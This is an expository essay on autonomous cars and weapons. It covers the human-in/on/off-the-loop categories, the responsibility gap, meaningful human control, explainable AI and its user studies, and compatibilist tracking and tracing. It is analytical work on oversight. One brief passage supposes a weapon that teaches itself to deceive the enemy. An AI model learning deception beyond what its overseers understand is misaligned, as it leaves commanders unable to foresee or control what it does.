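# Explainability, Meaningful Human Control and Fail-Proofness as Requirements for Self-Driving Cars and Autonomous Weapons

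## Autonomous cars and weapons, and the three demands made of them

An autonomous system is a machine that, once a person starts it, selects and carries out actions without anyone directing each one. A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes according to what its sensors detect. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Both can kill people, and both work in surroundings that nobody can fully describe in advance. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers have therefore made three demands of such machines. They should be explainable, so that a person can understand why they act as they do. They should remain under meaningful human control, so that people stay in charge of them and responsible for what they do. They should also be fail-proof, which literally means that they never fail.

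Armed forces are reorganising around these machines. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the US military was working towards a separate command for autonomous warfare, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed one.

### In, on and off the loop

The word "autonomous" covers very different arrangements, which are often sorted by what a person does while the machine is working. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons this way. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop supervises the machine and can override it. A person off the loop (Human Rights Watch wrote "out of the loop") neither approves actions nor supervises the machine while it operates.

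A car has its driver in the loop when it proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it. The Reaper, an armed drone that British crews fly by remote control, also has humans in the loop. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) quotes the British government's assurance to parliament that the aircraft releases weapons only on the flight crew's command.

With assisted cruise control, the driver is on the loop. The car holds its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches and can brake at any moment. The military counterpart is a ship's gun such as the Phalanx or the Goalkeeper, which shoots down incoming missiles. These guns date from the 1970s. As Schraagen describes in *Bounded Autonomy*, the crew sets limits for speed and angle of approach and switches the gun on. The gun then searches for, tracks and fires at anything within those limits, including friendly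 aircraft. People supervise it and can disable it, but they do not approve each shot. An earlier US Department of Defense directive allowed such weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle, provided that the weapons did not select human beings as targets.

People are off the loop in a driverless taxi. Its passengers do not watch the road, and although the company's staff may help a stranded car remotely, nobody approves or supervises each manoeuvre. People are also off the loop with anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the radio emissions of radar stations and jammers. The Harpy, a "loitering munition", circles over an area until it detects a target such as an enemy radar, then dives into it. Autonomy and intelligence are separate properties. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, points out that armed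 forces have used anti-radiation missiles and missile-defence guns for decades, mostly without any artificial intelligence.

The boundaries between these categories are not firm. A gun crew that stops paying attention moves from on the loop to off it, even though the gun itself has not changed. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous if it has very little human supervision. Governments draw the line elsewhere. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the current policy on such weapons, counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator can override it. Human Rights Watch (2023) found this definition almost unchanged from 2012.

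Much depends on the word "select". Someone who fires a guided missile knows the particular target, while someone who launches a Harpy knows only the type of target and the area. Some analysts consider this difference decisive. Schraagen gives it less weight because people programmed the target criteria in both cases. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (July 2026) still found no agreement on what "select" means.

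### Opacity

The older guns follow written rules. An engineer can read, check and change a rule such as "fire at anything approaching above this speed and within this angle". A neural network contains no such written rules. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and passes the result on. Engineers train it on examples for which they know the right output, adjusting the weights little by little until the network's output comes close to the right one. What the network has learned is spread across all its weights, so a reader can usually learn nothing from a single weight. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias called neural networks black boxes because engineers can feed in test cases and observe the results, but cannot look up what information the network holds or, more worryingly, what it lacks. Researchers have since found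 partial ways of reading the weights, but large networks are still normally opaque, meaning that people cannot follow their inner workings.

Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) give a military example in *Predictability & understanding technology*. Suppose engineers have trained a weapon to recognise tanks, but nobody knows which features of the images trigger it. Its commander can say little more than that it will attack things that resemble tanks. The commander cannot work out beforehand whether a tractor under a tarpaulin resembles a tank in the relevant way.

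### Three objections to autonomous weapons

Anyone who plans an attack has two especially relevant duties under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 36 observes that nobody can state the point at which harm becomes excessive. Finding it takes a moral judgement in each case.

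In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) group the ethical arguments against autonomous weapons into three objections. One is the factual claim that robots of the near future will be unable to draw the distinctions the law requires. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a soldier who tells a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter by understanding what each intends.

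This sort of objection can stop applying as the technology improves. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence expected artificial intelligence to be good enough for the task in less than fifteen years, and that period has now passed. Machines recognise objects far better than they did then. Whether a machine can judge proportionality is harder to settle, because testers need agreed answers to check it against and lawyers disagree about what those are. People also disagree about how to compare robots with soldiers. Defenders of the weapons say that robots would not harm civilians out of fear or anger, as soldiers sometimes do. Human Rights Watch replies that robots would also lack compassion, which sometimes stops a soldier from firing.

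Other critics, including the Holy See, hold that it is wrong in itself to put a machine, however advanced, in control of a person's life and death. The strength of this objection depends on what counts as handing over the decision. Article 36 (2016) argues that machines do not apply the law; they carry out a process that a commander anticipated when judging an attack lawful. A commander who fires a radar-homing missile at a known radar site has plainly made that judgement, but one who sends a weapon to hunt across a province for a week has judged much less.

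The objection does not apply well to cars, because they are not deployed to kill people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still want meaningful human control over cars because transport accidents can affect people's lives as much as military operations do.

The remaining objection is that when an autonomous weapon does something that would otherwise be a war crime, it may be difficult or impossible to hold anyone responsible. The same difficulty arises with autonomous cars.

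### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Matthias, who introduced the idea, began from the ordinary way of assigning blame. The operator is responsible for what happens if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. For example, a person who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the candlemaker is to blame. This is fair because responsibility follows control, and the manufacturer passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the device will do.

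Machines that keep learning while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, at great financial cost. The user gave no wrong command. The manufacturer built a sound learning method but could not have predicted this result, since the lift had changed its own settings after delivery. Such a lift learns by trial and error, so it cannot learn without making some errors. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines and would have to change its moral practice and its law instead.

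Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws a harsher conclusion from a military case. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asks who should be tried. The programmers may have warned the buyers of the risk, and they could not foresee the choices of a system that learns from experience. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not control the choice of target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be held responsible. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

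Sparrow acknowledges a weakness in his argument. If "autonomous" meant only "hard to predict", the officer would be like a gunner who knows that some shells land off target, and would remain responsible for the decision to fire. The responsibility gap arises only if the machine chooses its targets in some stronger sense, and Sparrow concedes that this sense must remain "somewhat mysterious". Matthias does not need this premise. For him it is enough that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the harm. But one could reply that someone can be held responsible for choosing to release an unpredictable machine, and Matthias accepts this when he allows that a lift manufacturer might be to blame for failing to advertise the dangers.

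Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a fatal crash in 2016, when a car in autonomous mode classified a large white truck ahead as part of the sky and its driver died. One might excuse the driver for trusting the car to detect a truck, while the manufacturer might answer that the driver should have been watching. If both excuses are good, nobody is to blame for the death. The law can still make someone pay, because some forms of civil liability require only that a party helped to cause the harm. Criminal guilt usually requires more, including knowledge and intention. With cars, the gap is therefore mainly in blame and less in compensation.

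### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Sparrow accepted keeping a person in the loop as a remedy for the short to medium term, but doubted that it would last. Air combat was becoming too fast for human decisions, enemies could jam the radio link between weapon and operator, and weapons that had to wait for approval would lose to those that did not. Human approval can also be a formality, as when a fighter pilot fires at an icon that a computer has marked as hostile. The pilot makes the final decision but depends on the computer for nearly everything that matters in making it.

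The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to deal with this problem. The British government had promised that weapons would always be under "human control", and in a 2013 paper the group asked it to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. At a minimum, this meant that operators would have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, that a person would take a positive action to start each attack, and that those responsible would be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 later set out two premises behind the phrase. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable. The second is that someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really exercising control.

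The group deliberately left "meaningful" undefined so that governments could define it. Diplomats at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons adopted the phrase, and it soon became less precise. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that many people dropped the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear whether they wanted control over each attack or over the weapon in general. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their 2018 paper because designers and policymakers had no theory of what the principle meant. They proposed two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and tracing requires at least one person to understand the system and know that they are answerable for it.

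### What each demand is for

People demand explainability because the machines are opaque. The commander of the tank-hunting weapon, for example, needs to know what will set it off. Meaningful human control addresses the responsibility gap, as well as some people's worry that it is wrong to leave killing to machines. The demand that machines be fail-proof addresses the fear that they will hit the wrong person, whether a civilian in a war zone or a driver behind a white truck.

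The demands support one another up to a point. Minor and colleagues argue that users can take responsibility for a weapon's effects only if they understand what triggers it, so some explanation is part of control. But a machine can meet one demand without meeting another. For example, a perfectly reliable weapon would work as well for a war criminal as for anyone else. Wood argues that soldiers can use a simple weapon responsibly if they can predict when it will and won't work, even if they can't explain why.

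Predictability seems to serve all three demands. Article 36 lists predictable technology among the key elements of human control and adds that a technology unpredictable by design is harder to control. But predictability can be a weakness when people respond to what they expect a machine to do. The American directive requires autonomous weapons to function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures, and an enemy who knows exactly how a weapon will move can prepare for it. A pedestrian who knows that a self-driving car will always stop can step in front of it at will. In such contests, a machine may do better by choosing among its options at random with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. It would then be unpredictable by design, and it is far from obvious that anyone could still explain its behaviour, control it or rely on it not to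 fail.

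## What it means for a system to be explainable

"Transparent", "traceable" and "explainable" mean different things, though people often treat them as synonyms. The differences matter for weapons because an army may be willing to explain a machine to its own officers while keeping the explanation from everyone else.

A process is traceable if people can link particular outputs to the inputs that produced them. It is explainable if someone can also put that link into words, so that a listener learns why the output followed. It is strictly transparent if its owner publishes information about it, whether or not it is traceable or explainable. For example, a company can announce that its product contains a black box without being able to say how the box works. Full transparency requires publishing an explanation of the process.

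Traceability is a technical property of a machine, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's "tracing" is a condition that the people who design or use the machine must meet.

### One braking decision

Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard on a clear road and the car behind hits it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides such a car's work into four stages. Perception detects the road surface and the objects on it, using cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light). Localisation works out the car's position. Planning chooses a route and a manoeuvre, and control carries out the manoeuvre.

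Suppose investigators want to know why a self-driving car braked. They replay the recorded sensor data and find that the perception network detected a pedestrian. They then edit the images piece by piece and find that the detection disappears when they remove a shadow on the road, which traces the braking to the shadow. They can also explain the braking if they can truthfully say that the network classified the shadow as a pedestrian and that the planner stops for pedestrians. But the editing might instead lead them to a scatter of pixels that matches nothing people have a word for. They would then know which input made the car brake but could not explain the braking.

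Publishing information about a decision is separate from being able to explain it. If the company posts the raw recording online, it is strictly transparent, even though most readers will see only numbers. The decision is explainable but not transparent if the company finds out about the shadow and keeps quiet.

An explanation can also stop too early. A Tesla failed to brake in 2016 because its software classified a truck as sky. This explains the failure, but not why the network made that classification or whether it would do so again. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, point out that when courts ask what happened and why, they want to know what ought to have happened. If a doctor misdiagnoses a patient, a court asks what information the doctor considered and how the doctor reasoned, then compares the answer with what a competent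 doctor would do. Driving software has no agreed standard of this kind. No human driver ought to mistake a truck for the sky, yet Reed and colleagues also say that Teslas driving themselves had until then been in far fewer accidents than human drivers would have been.

The same machine can be a black box to one person and not to another. A developer may understand a rule about the colour value of a pixel at a certain position, while a judge or a passenger learns nothing from it. Explainability also depends on when the explanation is needed. Reed and colleagues note that experts can often explain a failure afterwards, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a car on the road needs an explanation beforehand, which is harder to provide.

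### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Engineers can make a system explainable by building it from a model simple enough to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts that draws on more than 130 factors and whose workings are a trade secret.

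The short model looks handmade, but a computer found it by searching for the list of rules that minimises this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the program will include an extra rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Without this penalty, a program may add hundreds of conditions that fit the data slightly better but that nobody can understand.

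*No silver bullet* argues that people who inspect a supposedly readable model by eye can end up with explanations full of conditions that made no difference to the result. It proposes having a computer work out a correct explanation without such conditions, for readable models as well as opaque ones.

The other approach leaves the opaque model as it is and adds an explanation afterwards. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the output, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan". An example-based explanation shows past cases that resemble the present one. For images, engineers often use a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the network's score for a label. One way to make one is to calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

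Rudin shows that a heat map may explain little about a network's decision, because it indicates where the network found relevant information but not what it did with it. In one example, a network classifies a photograph of a dog. The heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" highlights parts of the dog, but the map for "transverse flute" looks almost the same, so the map doesn't explain why the network chose "husky" over "flute". Researchers often print only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label looks just as convincing. A heat map can still reveal that a network relies on the wrong part of a picture, as with the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

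Rudin objects more generally that explanations added afterwards are sometimes false. If an explanation matched the original model in every case, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users do not know which. Even an explanation that reproduces every output may do so for different reasons. Criminal history is correlated with race in American data, so a rule that mentions race could quite closely imitate an arrest-prediction model that never used race.

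This exposes a weakness in the definition of explainability, which requires that someone can put the link between input and output into words but includes no way to check that the words are true. Engineers do have partial checks, such as replacing the features that an explanation ranks highest with values from other cases. If the model's confidence in its answer hardly drops, those features were not the real reason for it.

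### Whether explanations help people

Even a true explanation is useful only if it helps someone make a better decision. Researchers rarely check whether it does, as *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. In it, 57 people with some experience of AI reviewed the same 20 verdicts from a program that looks for cyberattacks on drones. The program was right in 14 cases and wrong in six, and its stated confidence did not indicate which verdicts were right. A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third also had a dashboard showing the features that counted most, the changes that would have reversed the verdict, and the effect of altering the inputs. The rest could ask a chatbot for the same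 information in ordinary language. Everyone recorded a judgement before and after using what they had been given.

| Average per participant | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the program's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the program was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

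The explanations made people more accurate overall but much worse at catching the program's mistakes. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%. The chatbot group scored about that, and the dashboard group only slightly higher. The explanations seem to have helped mainly by persuading people to agree with a program that was usually right. The participants were not soldiers or pilots, and they were reviewing past alerts. People under fire would have less time to check.

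Some kinds of explanation may help people more than others. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified cases from tables and short texts. Showing them similar past cases improved their performance on both tasks, but highlighting the important features, as a heat map does, did not improve it on either.

Studies of cars have mostly measured how people feel rather than how well they drive. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports an experiment in which a car drove equally well in every condition but gave explanations with no errors, smaller errors or larger errors. Average confidence in its driving was 5.16 with accurate explanations, 3.68 with smaller errors and 2.84 with larger ones. People judged the driving partly by the explanations. That is reasonable if a wrong explanation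 is a sign that the car has misread the road, but it also means that fluent, accurate explanations could make people more confident in a car than its driving justifies.

*Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) reports a study with 35 participants, 12 of them blind or visually impaired. Spoken information about the journey raised their trust and sense of understanding. The researchers warn that the questionnaire tends to give higher scores whenever people receive more information, whether or not they understand more.

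Trust may be the wrong goal when a driver has to supervise the car. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes a study by Helldin and colleagues in which the car displayed its uncertainty. Drivers trusted the automation less and took control sooner, which a safety engineer might count as a success.

### What NATO and the Pentagon ask for

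In 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five principles requiring military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO adopted a similar set in 2021 that added explainability to traceability. Neither list includes transparency as a separate principle, since armed forces keep much of what they know about their weapons secret.

Traceability and explainability support the other principles. If investigators cannot link an output to an input, they will struggle to work out whose decision led to that output. Engineers must find out that a decision depended on a bias before they can correct the bias.

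NATO promises that its AI applications will be "appropriately understandable". The word "appropriately" means that NATO does not demand complete explanations, which today's large neural networks could not provide. It leaves open how much understanding is enough, who must have it, and whether they need it before an attack or only in an inquiry afterwards. NATO's public documents do not set a level, so the answer depends on the tests each system must pass. The principle could be read as requiring every system to be understandable to some degree. It could also be read as allowing the appropriate level for some systems to be zero, in which case a commander could use a completely opaque weapon without breaching it.

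*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), published by the US Department of Defense, describes explainability as a way to control some risks. If explainability is one safeguard among several, a developer might similarly argue that extensive testing can replace it.

### Accuracy, secrecy and trust

Those who would permit systems with no explainability offer three arguments. The first is that opaque models are more accurate than explainable ones at some tasks. In a weapon, lower accuracy can mean a dead civilian or a lost battle, whereas an explanation only helps people understand an error that has already happened. They conclude that it would be wrong to accept more deaths in order to understand them better.

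Rudin denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She finds that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of past offences. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models brought larger gains, because it let the team notice and correct errors in the data.

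Rudin's evidence is weaker for self-driving cars and many of the newer autonomous weapons, because they have to recognise objects in images. She accepts that deep neural networks have brought major gains in image recognition, and claims only that engineers can build some forms of interpretability into them without losing accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* adds that many real problems are too complicated for any readable model to represent well. Requiring interpretability may therefore make image recognition less accurate.

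The other half of the argument, that explanations help only after the event, is less convincing. Rudin describes a network that analysed X-rays and had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's body. Such a network can score well in tests and then fail in a hospital with different equipment. An explanation that reveals the flaw before anyone relies on the network prevents errors. It also shows that the accuracy measured in tests, on which the whole argument rests, may not hold for soldiers in the field. Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate a readable model would be at the same task, so that buyers can see what they gain by giving up readability.

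According to the argument from secrecy, explanations are dangerous because many defences against attempts to fool an AI system work only while the enemy does not know about them. A spy who obtained an analysis of how a weapon recognises its targets would learn how to hide from the weapon, so it might be safer never to produce such an analysis.

Rudin argues that if people can cheat a civilian system once they understand it, its designers were probably measuring the wrong thing. A good credit score, for example, should rise only when someone becomes more creditworthy. This argument does not carry over to war, because a tank is still a target if an enemy learns how to disguise it as a bus. A better reply is that an army can explain a weapon without publishing the explanation. It can explain the weapon to its own engineers, commanders and investigators and classify the explanation, as it classifies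 the weapon's design. The explanation could still leak, but so could the software, which an enemy could then analyse for itself. An army also takes a risk if it does not understand its own network. Kapusta and colleagues warn that small, deliberate changes to an input can fool AI models, and the army may discover such a weakness only after its enemies do.

The argument from trust starts from the observation that people come to rely on things that work. Radiologists use image-reading systems that nobody can fully explain, because the systems have a good record. If a targeting system very rarely mistakes a harmless object for a target, its users will trust it too, with good reason.

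Research on cars gives this some support. *From Black Box to Transparency* cites studies in which explanations made no significant difference to trust, and others that treat transparency as essential to it. But a record of success justifies trust only in conditions like those where the system succeeded, and in war the enemy tries to change the conditions. Trust is also not the same as good judgement. In the experiment with drone alerts, the people who had the chatbot agreed with the program most often and caught the fewest of its mistakes. This counts against any argument that rests on trust, including the common argument that machines should explain themselves so that people will trust them.

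Even people who make these three arguments find opacity hard to accept in one case. A weapon might teach itself to deceive the enemy. The law of war allows some deceptions and forbids others, so the weapon's commanders would need to understand what it had learned.

### Soldiers, designers and investigators

Wood is less concerned with how much explanation a weapon should provide than with who would use the explanation. Explanations help engineers train a system and repair it when it does something unexpected, but Wood thinks they are much less useful to the people who take it into battle.

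Nobody watches an off-the-loop weapon while it operates, so nobody can act on an explanation during that time. Reading explanations in advance does not solve this, because the weapon may meet a target from any angle, in any light and at any temperature, and each of these may affect what it does. A list covering every combination would be too long to use, and a shorter list would leave out cases that might matter. After the weapon has returned or struck its target, investigators can use whatever explanation it recorded.

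This argument is sound for explanations of single decisions, but less persuasive against explanations of how a weapon behaves in general. If the commander of Minor and colleagues' tank-hunting weapon learned that it responds mainly to gun barrels and caterpillar tracks, the commander could keep it away from a district full of bulldozers. Such an explanation is incomplete, but it helps people decide where and when to release an off-the-loop weapon, which is the most important decision they make about it.

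When people are in or on the loop, someone is available to read an explanation and stop an attack, but Wood sees other difficulties. Soldiers may have only seconds to read it. A short explanation may omit the factor that caused the machine's error, as Rudin's heat maps do, while a full one may take a computer scientist to understand. Commanders may also conclude that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system, and so cut back on training, which would make explainability a formality before deployment.

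Wood would rather give each system a handler who trains with it for a long time, as a soldier does with a combat dog. A dog's mind is opaque, yet a good handler knows when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by a pet dog called Buddy, including sniffing for food Buddy suspects is there and sniffing for food Buddy knows is there. A written description would not help a stranger much, because a stranger who read that the second kind is faster and more frantic would not know what it was faster than.

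Wood's military example is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew misidentified the aircraft while using an advanced combat system. Wood blames overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. On this account, everything about the system could in principle be explained, and a better explanation of how it worked would not have saved the airliner.

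The comparison with dogs is imperfect because a software update can change a weapon's behavior overnight while leaving it outwardly the same. The handler's experience would then be of how the weapon used to behave. That experience may also be a poor guide to situations that neither the handler nor the machine has met. Predicting an opaque system is a separate problem from explaining it. Still, the drone experiment supports Wood's concern that explanations can make people less careful.

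### Explaining decisions instead of machines

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to requiring that systems be explainable and argues that people should ask which decisions need explaining, not which machines. Robbins compares this to how parents treat a child. They expect her to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. The harmful act calls for an explanation, and it would be odd to require that children in general be explicable.

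Many uses of AI would then need no explanation. A program that plays the board game Go harms nobody with a bad move. Robbins also mentions software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and did so about 30 seconds faster. A rule that all AI must be explicable would keep this software out of use. Robbins acknowledges that operators might start to dismiss cardiac arrests that the software misses, which makes the example less clear-cut.

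Robbins thinks an explanation is necessary when a machine's decision can seriously harm someone, because it allows a person to accept, challenge or overrule the decision. This is how explicability serves meaningful human control. But to judge an explanation, Robbins argues, a person has to know which reasons are acceptable. Someone who reviews a refused loan, for example, must know that debt is a proper reason and skin colour is not. If people already know the proper reasons, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. Robbins concludes that opaque machine learning should not make decisions that require an explanation.

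Robbins's view, applied to weapons, is stricter than anything NATO has adopted. It implies that an opaque network should never make the decision to kill someone, however accurate the network is, because that decision plainly requires an explanation.

If people know which reasons justify a decision, they can arguably write rules for it and do without machine learning. This argument works better for loans than for driving. Everyone knows that a pedestrian in the road is a good reason to brake, but nobody can write rules that identify every pedestrian from the pixels of a camera image, which is why engineers turned to machine learning. A car's designers can therefore use a neural network to identify what is on the road and a readable rule to determine when the car brakes. Investigators can explain the decision to brake by pointing to the rule, and they can judge the network by how often it is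 right, much as people judge a driver's eyesight.

Dividing the work this way helps less in a weapon. Programmers can easily write a rule that permits attacks only on combatants, but telling combatants from civilians is hard. If a neural network does that, the judgement that most needs explaining remains opaque.

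## Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control

An army could have a person approve each attack even if an opaque network decides who counts as a combatant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, like Article 36, think that someone who merely presses a button when a light goes on has no real control. This person is in the loop and helps to cause every death, but cannot influence how the system chooses the target, which is the most morally important step.

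Giving the operator more information does not always help. An operator who can see the target and presses the button deliberately may still be unable to respond properly in the few seconds available, or may wrongly believe that the machine can recognise an ambulance. A government also cannot create control by announcing that operators will answer for whatever their weapons do. Convicting an operator who had no real control would be difficult as well as unfair, because criminal guilt usually depends on knowledge and intention.

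Control must therefore involve more than being present and causing the outcome. Philosophers of free will have long asked what else it requires in ordinary human actions, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their answer from that debate.

### Why they build on compatibilism

Everything a person does seems to have causes in their genes, brain, upbringing and circumstances. Incompatibilists hold that nobody is responsible for an action if these causes fully explain it. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians, believe that humans have a special power to escape these causes. Others, called free will sceptics, believe that humans lack this power and are never responsible for anything. Compatibilists believe that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, if the causes are of the right kind.

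Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt compatibilism because it suits their question, without trying to prove it. If sceptics about responsibility are right, nobody is responsible for what a weapon does, or even for a stabbing. If responsibility comes from a power that only humans have, it may seem to disappear whenever a human hands a decision to a machine. They note that this thought often underlies the claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves.

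A libertarian could reject that last step by arguing that a commander might use this special human power in deciding to launch the weapon, and therefore be responsible for the results. If so, the account depends less on compatibilism than the paper suggests, and readers who reject compatibilism may still accept much of what follows.

Early compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes and David Hume thought an action was free if it came from the person's own desires and not from outside force. That standard is too easy to meet, because people with severe mental disorders also act on their own desires, yet they are often excused for what they do. Compatibilists today usually require a capacity for rational control.

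### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt the version from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Fischer and Ravizza call the process in a person that leads to an action a "mechanism". A person has guidance control over the action if the mechanism responds to reasons and is the person's own.

Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble on the street, know that helping would be safe and right, and still be unable to leave the house. The mechanism behind this person's behaviour does not respond to a strong reason that the person recognises, so the person has an excuse for not helping.

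Fischer and Ravizza cannot require a mechanism to respond to every good reason, because then anyone who knowingly did wrong would lack control and escape blame. They also cannot accept a mechanism that responds only to a single odd reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates a standard between these with Matilda, who is waltzing and would not stop for $100 but would stop for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, her responses would make no sense and she would lack guidance control. If she would stop for $1,000 or any larger sum, her responses make enough sense. She may keep dancing after hearing that her mother is badly hurt, while admitting that she ought to go and help. She recognises that reason without acting on it, and she is to blame for staying because she responds sensibly to many other reasons.

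The theory examines the mechanism behind an action rather than the whole person because someone can act freely even when they could not have acted differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa plays the banjo because he wants to. Unknown to him, a demon will force him to continue if he shows any sign of stopping, but it never has to intervene. Zappa could not have stopped, yet he plays freely because, without the demon, the process that moves him would have led him to stop for a good reason, such as a request from Jimi Hendrix to play the guitar instead.

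This feature makes the theory easier to extend to machines. Engineers can take the process that led to an attack and ask what it would have done if the reasons had been different, without having to decide whether the weapon has free will.

A mechanism is a person's own if the person has taken responsibility for it. To do this, people must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects, and they must base these beliefs on good evidence. Someone who settles a matter by tossing a coin, for instance, owns that method of deciding. Beth does not own her mechanism if somebody brainwashes her overnight to make her mind almost identical to that of Ann, a very different woman. If both women do the same thing the next day for the same reasons, only Ann has guidance control.

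Philosophers have raised two difficulties about ownership. First, a more thorough manipulator could also implant the beliefs through which a person takes responsibility, and the victim would then appear to own the mechanism. Second, and more important for weapons, if people are responsible only when they see themselves as responsible, they could escape blame by never thinking about their responsibility, even though others often blame them for that failure.

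Fischer and Ravizza were concerned with mechanisms inside one person's head. Drawing on philosophers who hold that human thinking extends to the tools people use, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which a commander acts. This step requires only that people carry out decisions through machines, as they do through written orders and subordinates, not that a weapon is literally part of anyone's mind. The requirement that a mechanism respond to reasons then becomes tracking, and the requirement of ownership becomes tracing.

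### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use "tracking" in a sense that comes from Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge, rather than the usual military sense of following a target with a radar or camera.

Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. The following case shows what is wrong with that definition. You are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final, and Federer is about to win. You make coffee, come back, see Federer serving for the match and switch off the television, convinced that he is champion. But rain stopped play while you were in the kitchen, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes and Federer does win. Your belief was true and justified, but you did not know that Federer had won.

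According to Nozick, you do not know that Federer won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost. He holds that to know something, a person must have a true belief that follows the facts, as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature. This means that the person would not believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these conditions to a system that a soldier uses to find out whether there are children at a target:

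- If children were not present, the system would not report them.
- If children were present, the system would report them.

Both sentences are subjunctive conditionals, so they concern what would happen in other circumstances as well as what does happen. In elementary logic, "if children are present, the system reports them" is true whenever no children are present, so a sensor with a dead battery would satisfy it at every empty site. But the sensor fails Nozick's test, because it would still report nothing if a child walked in.

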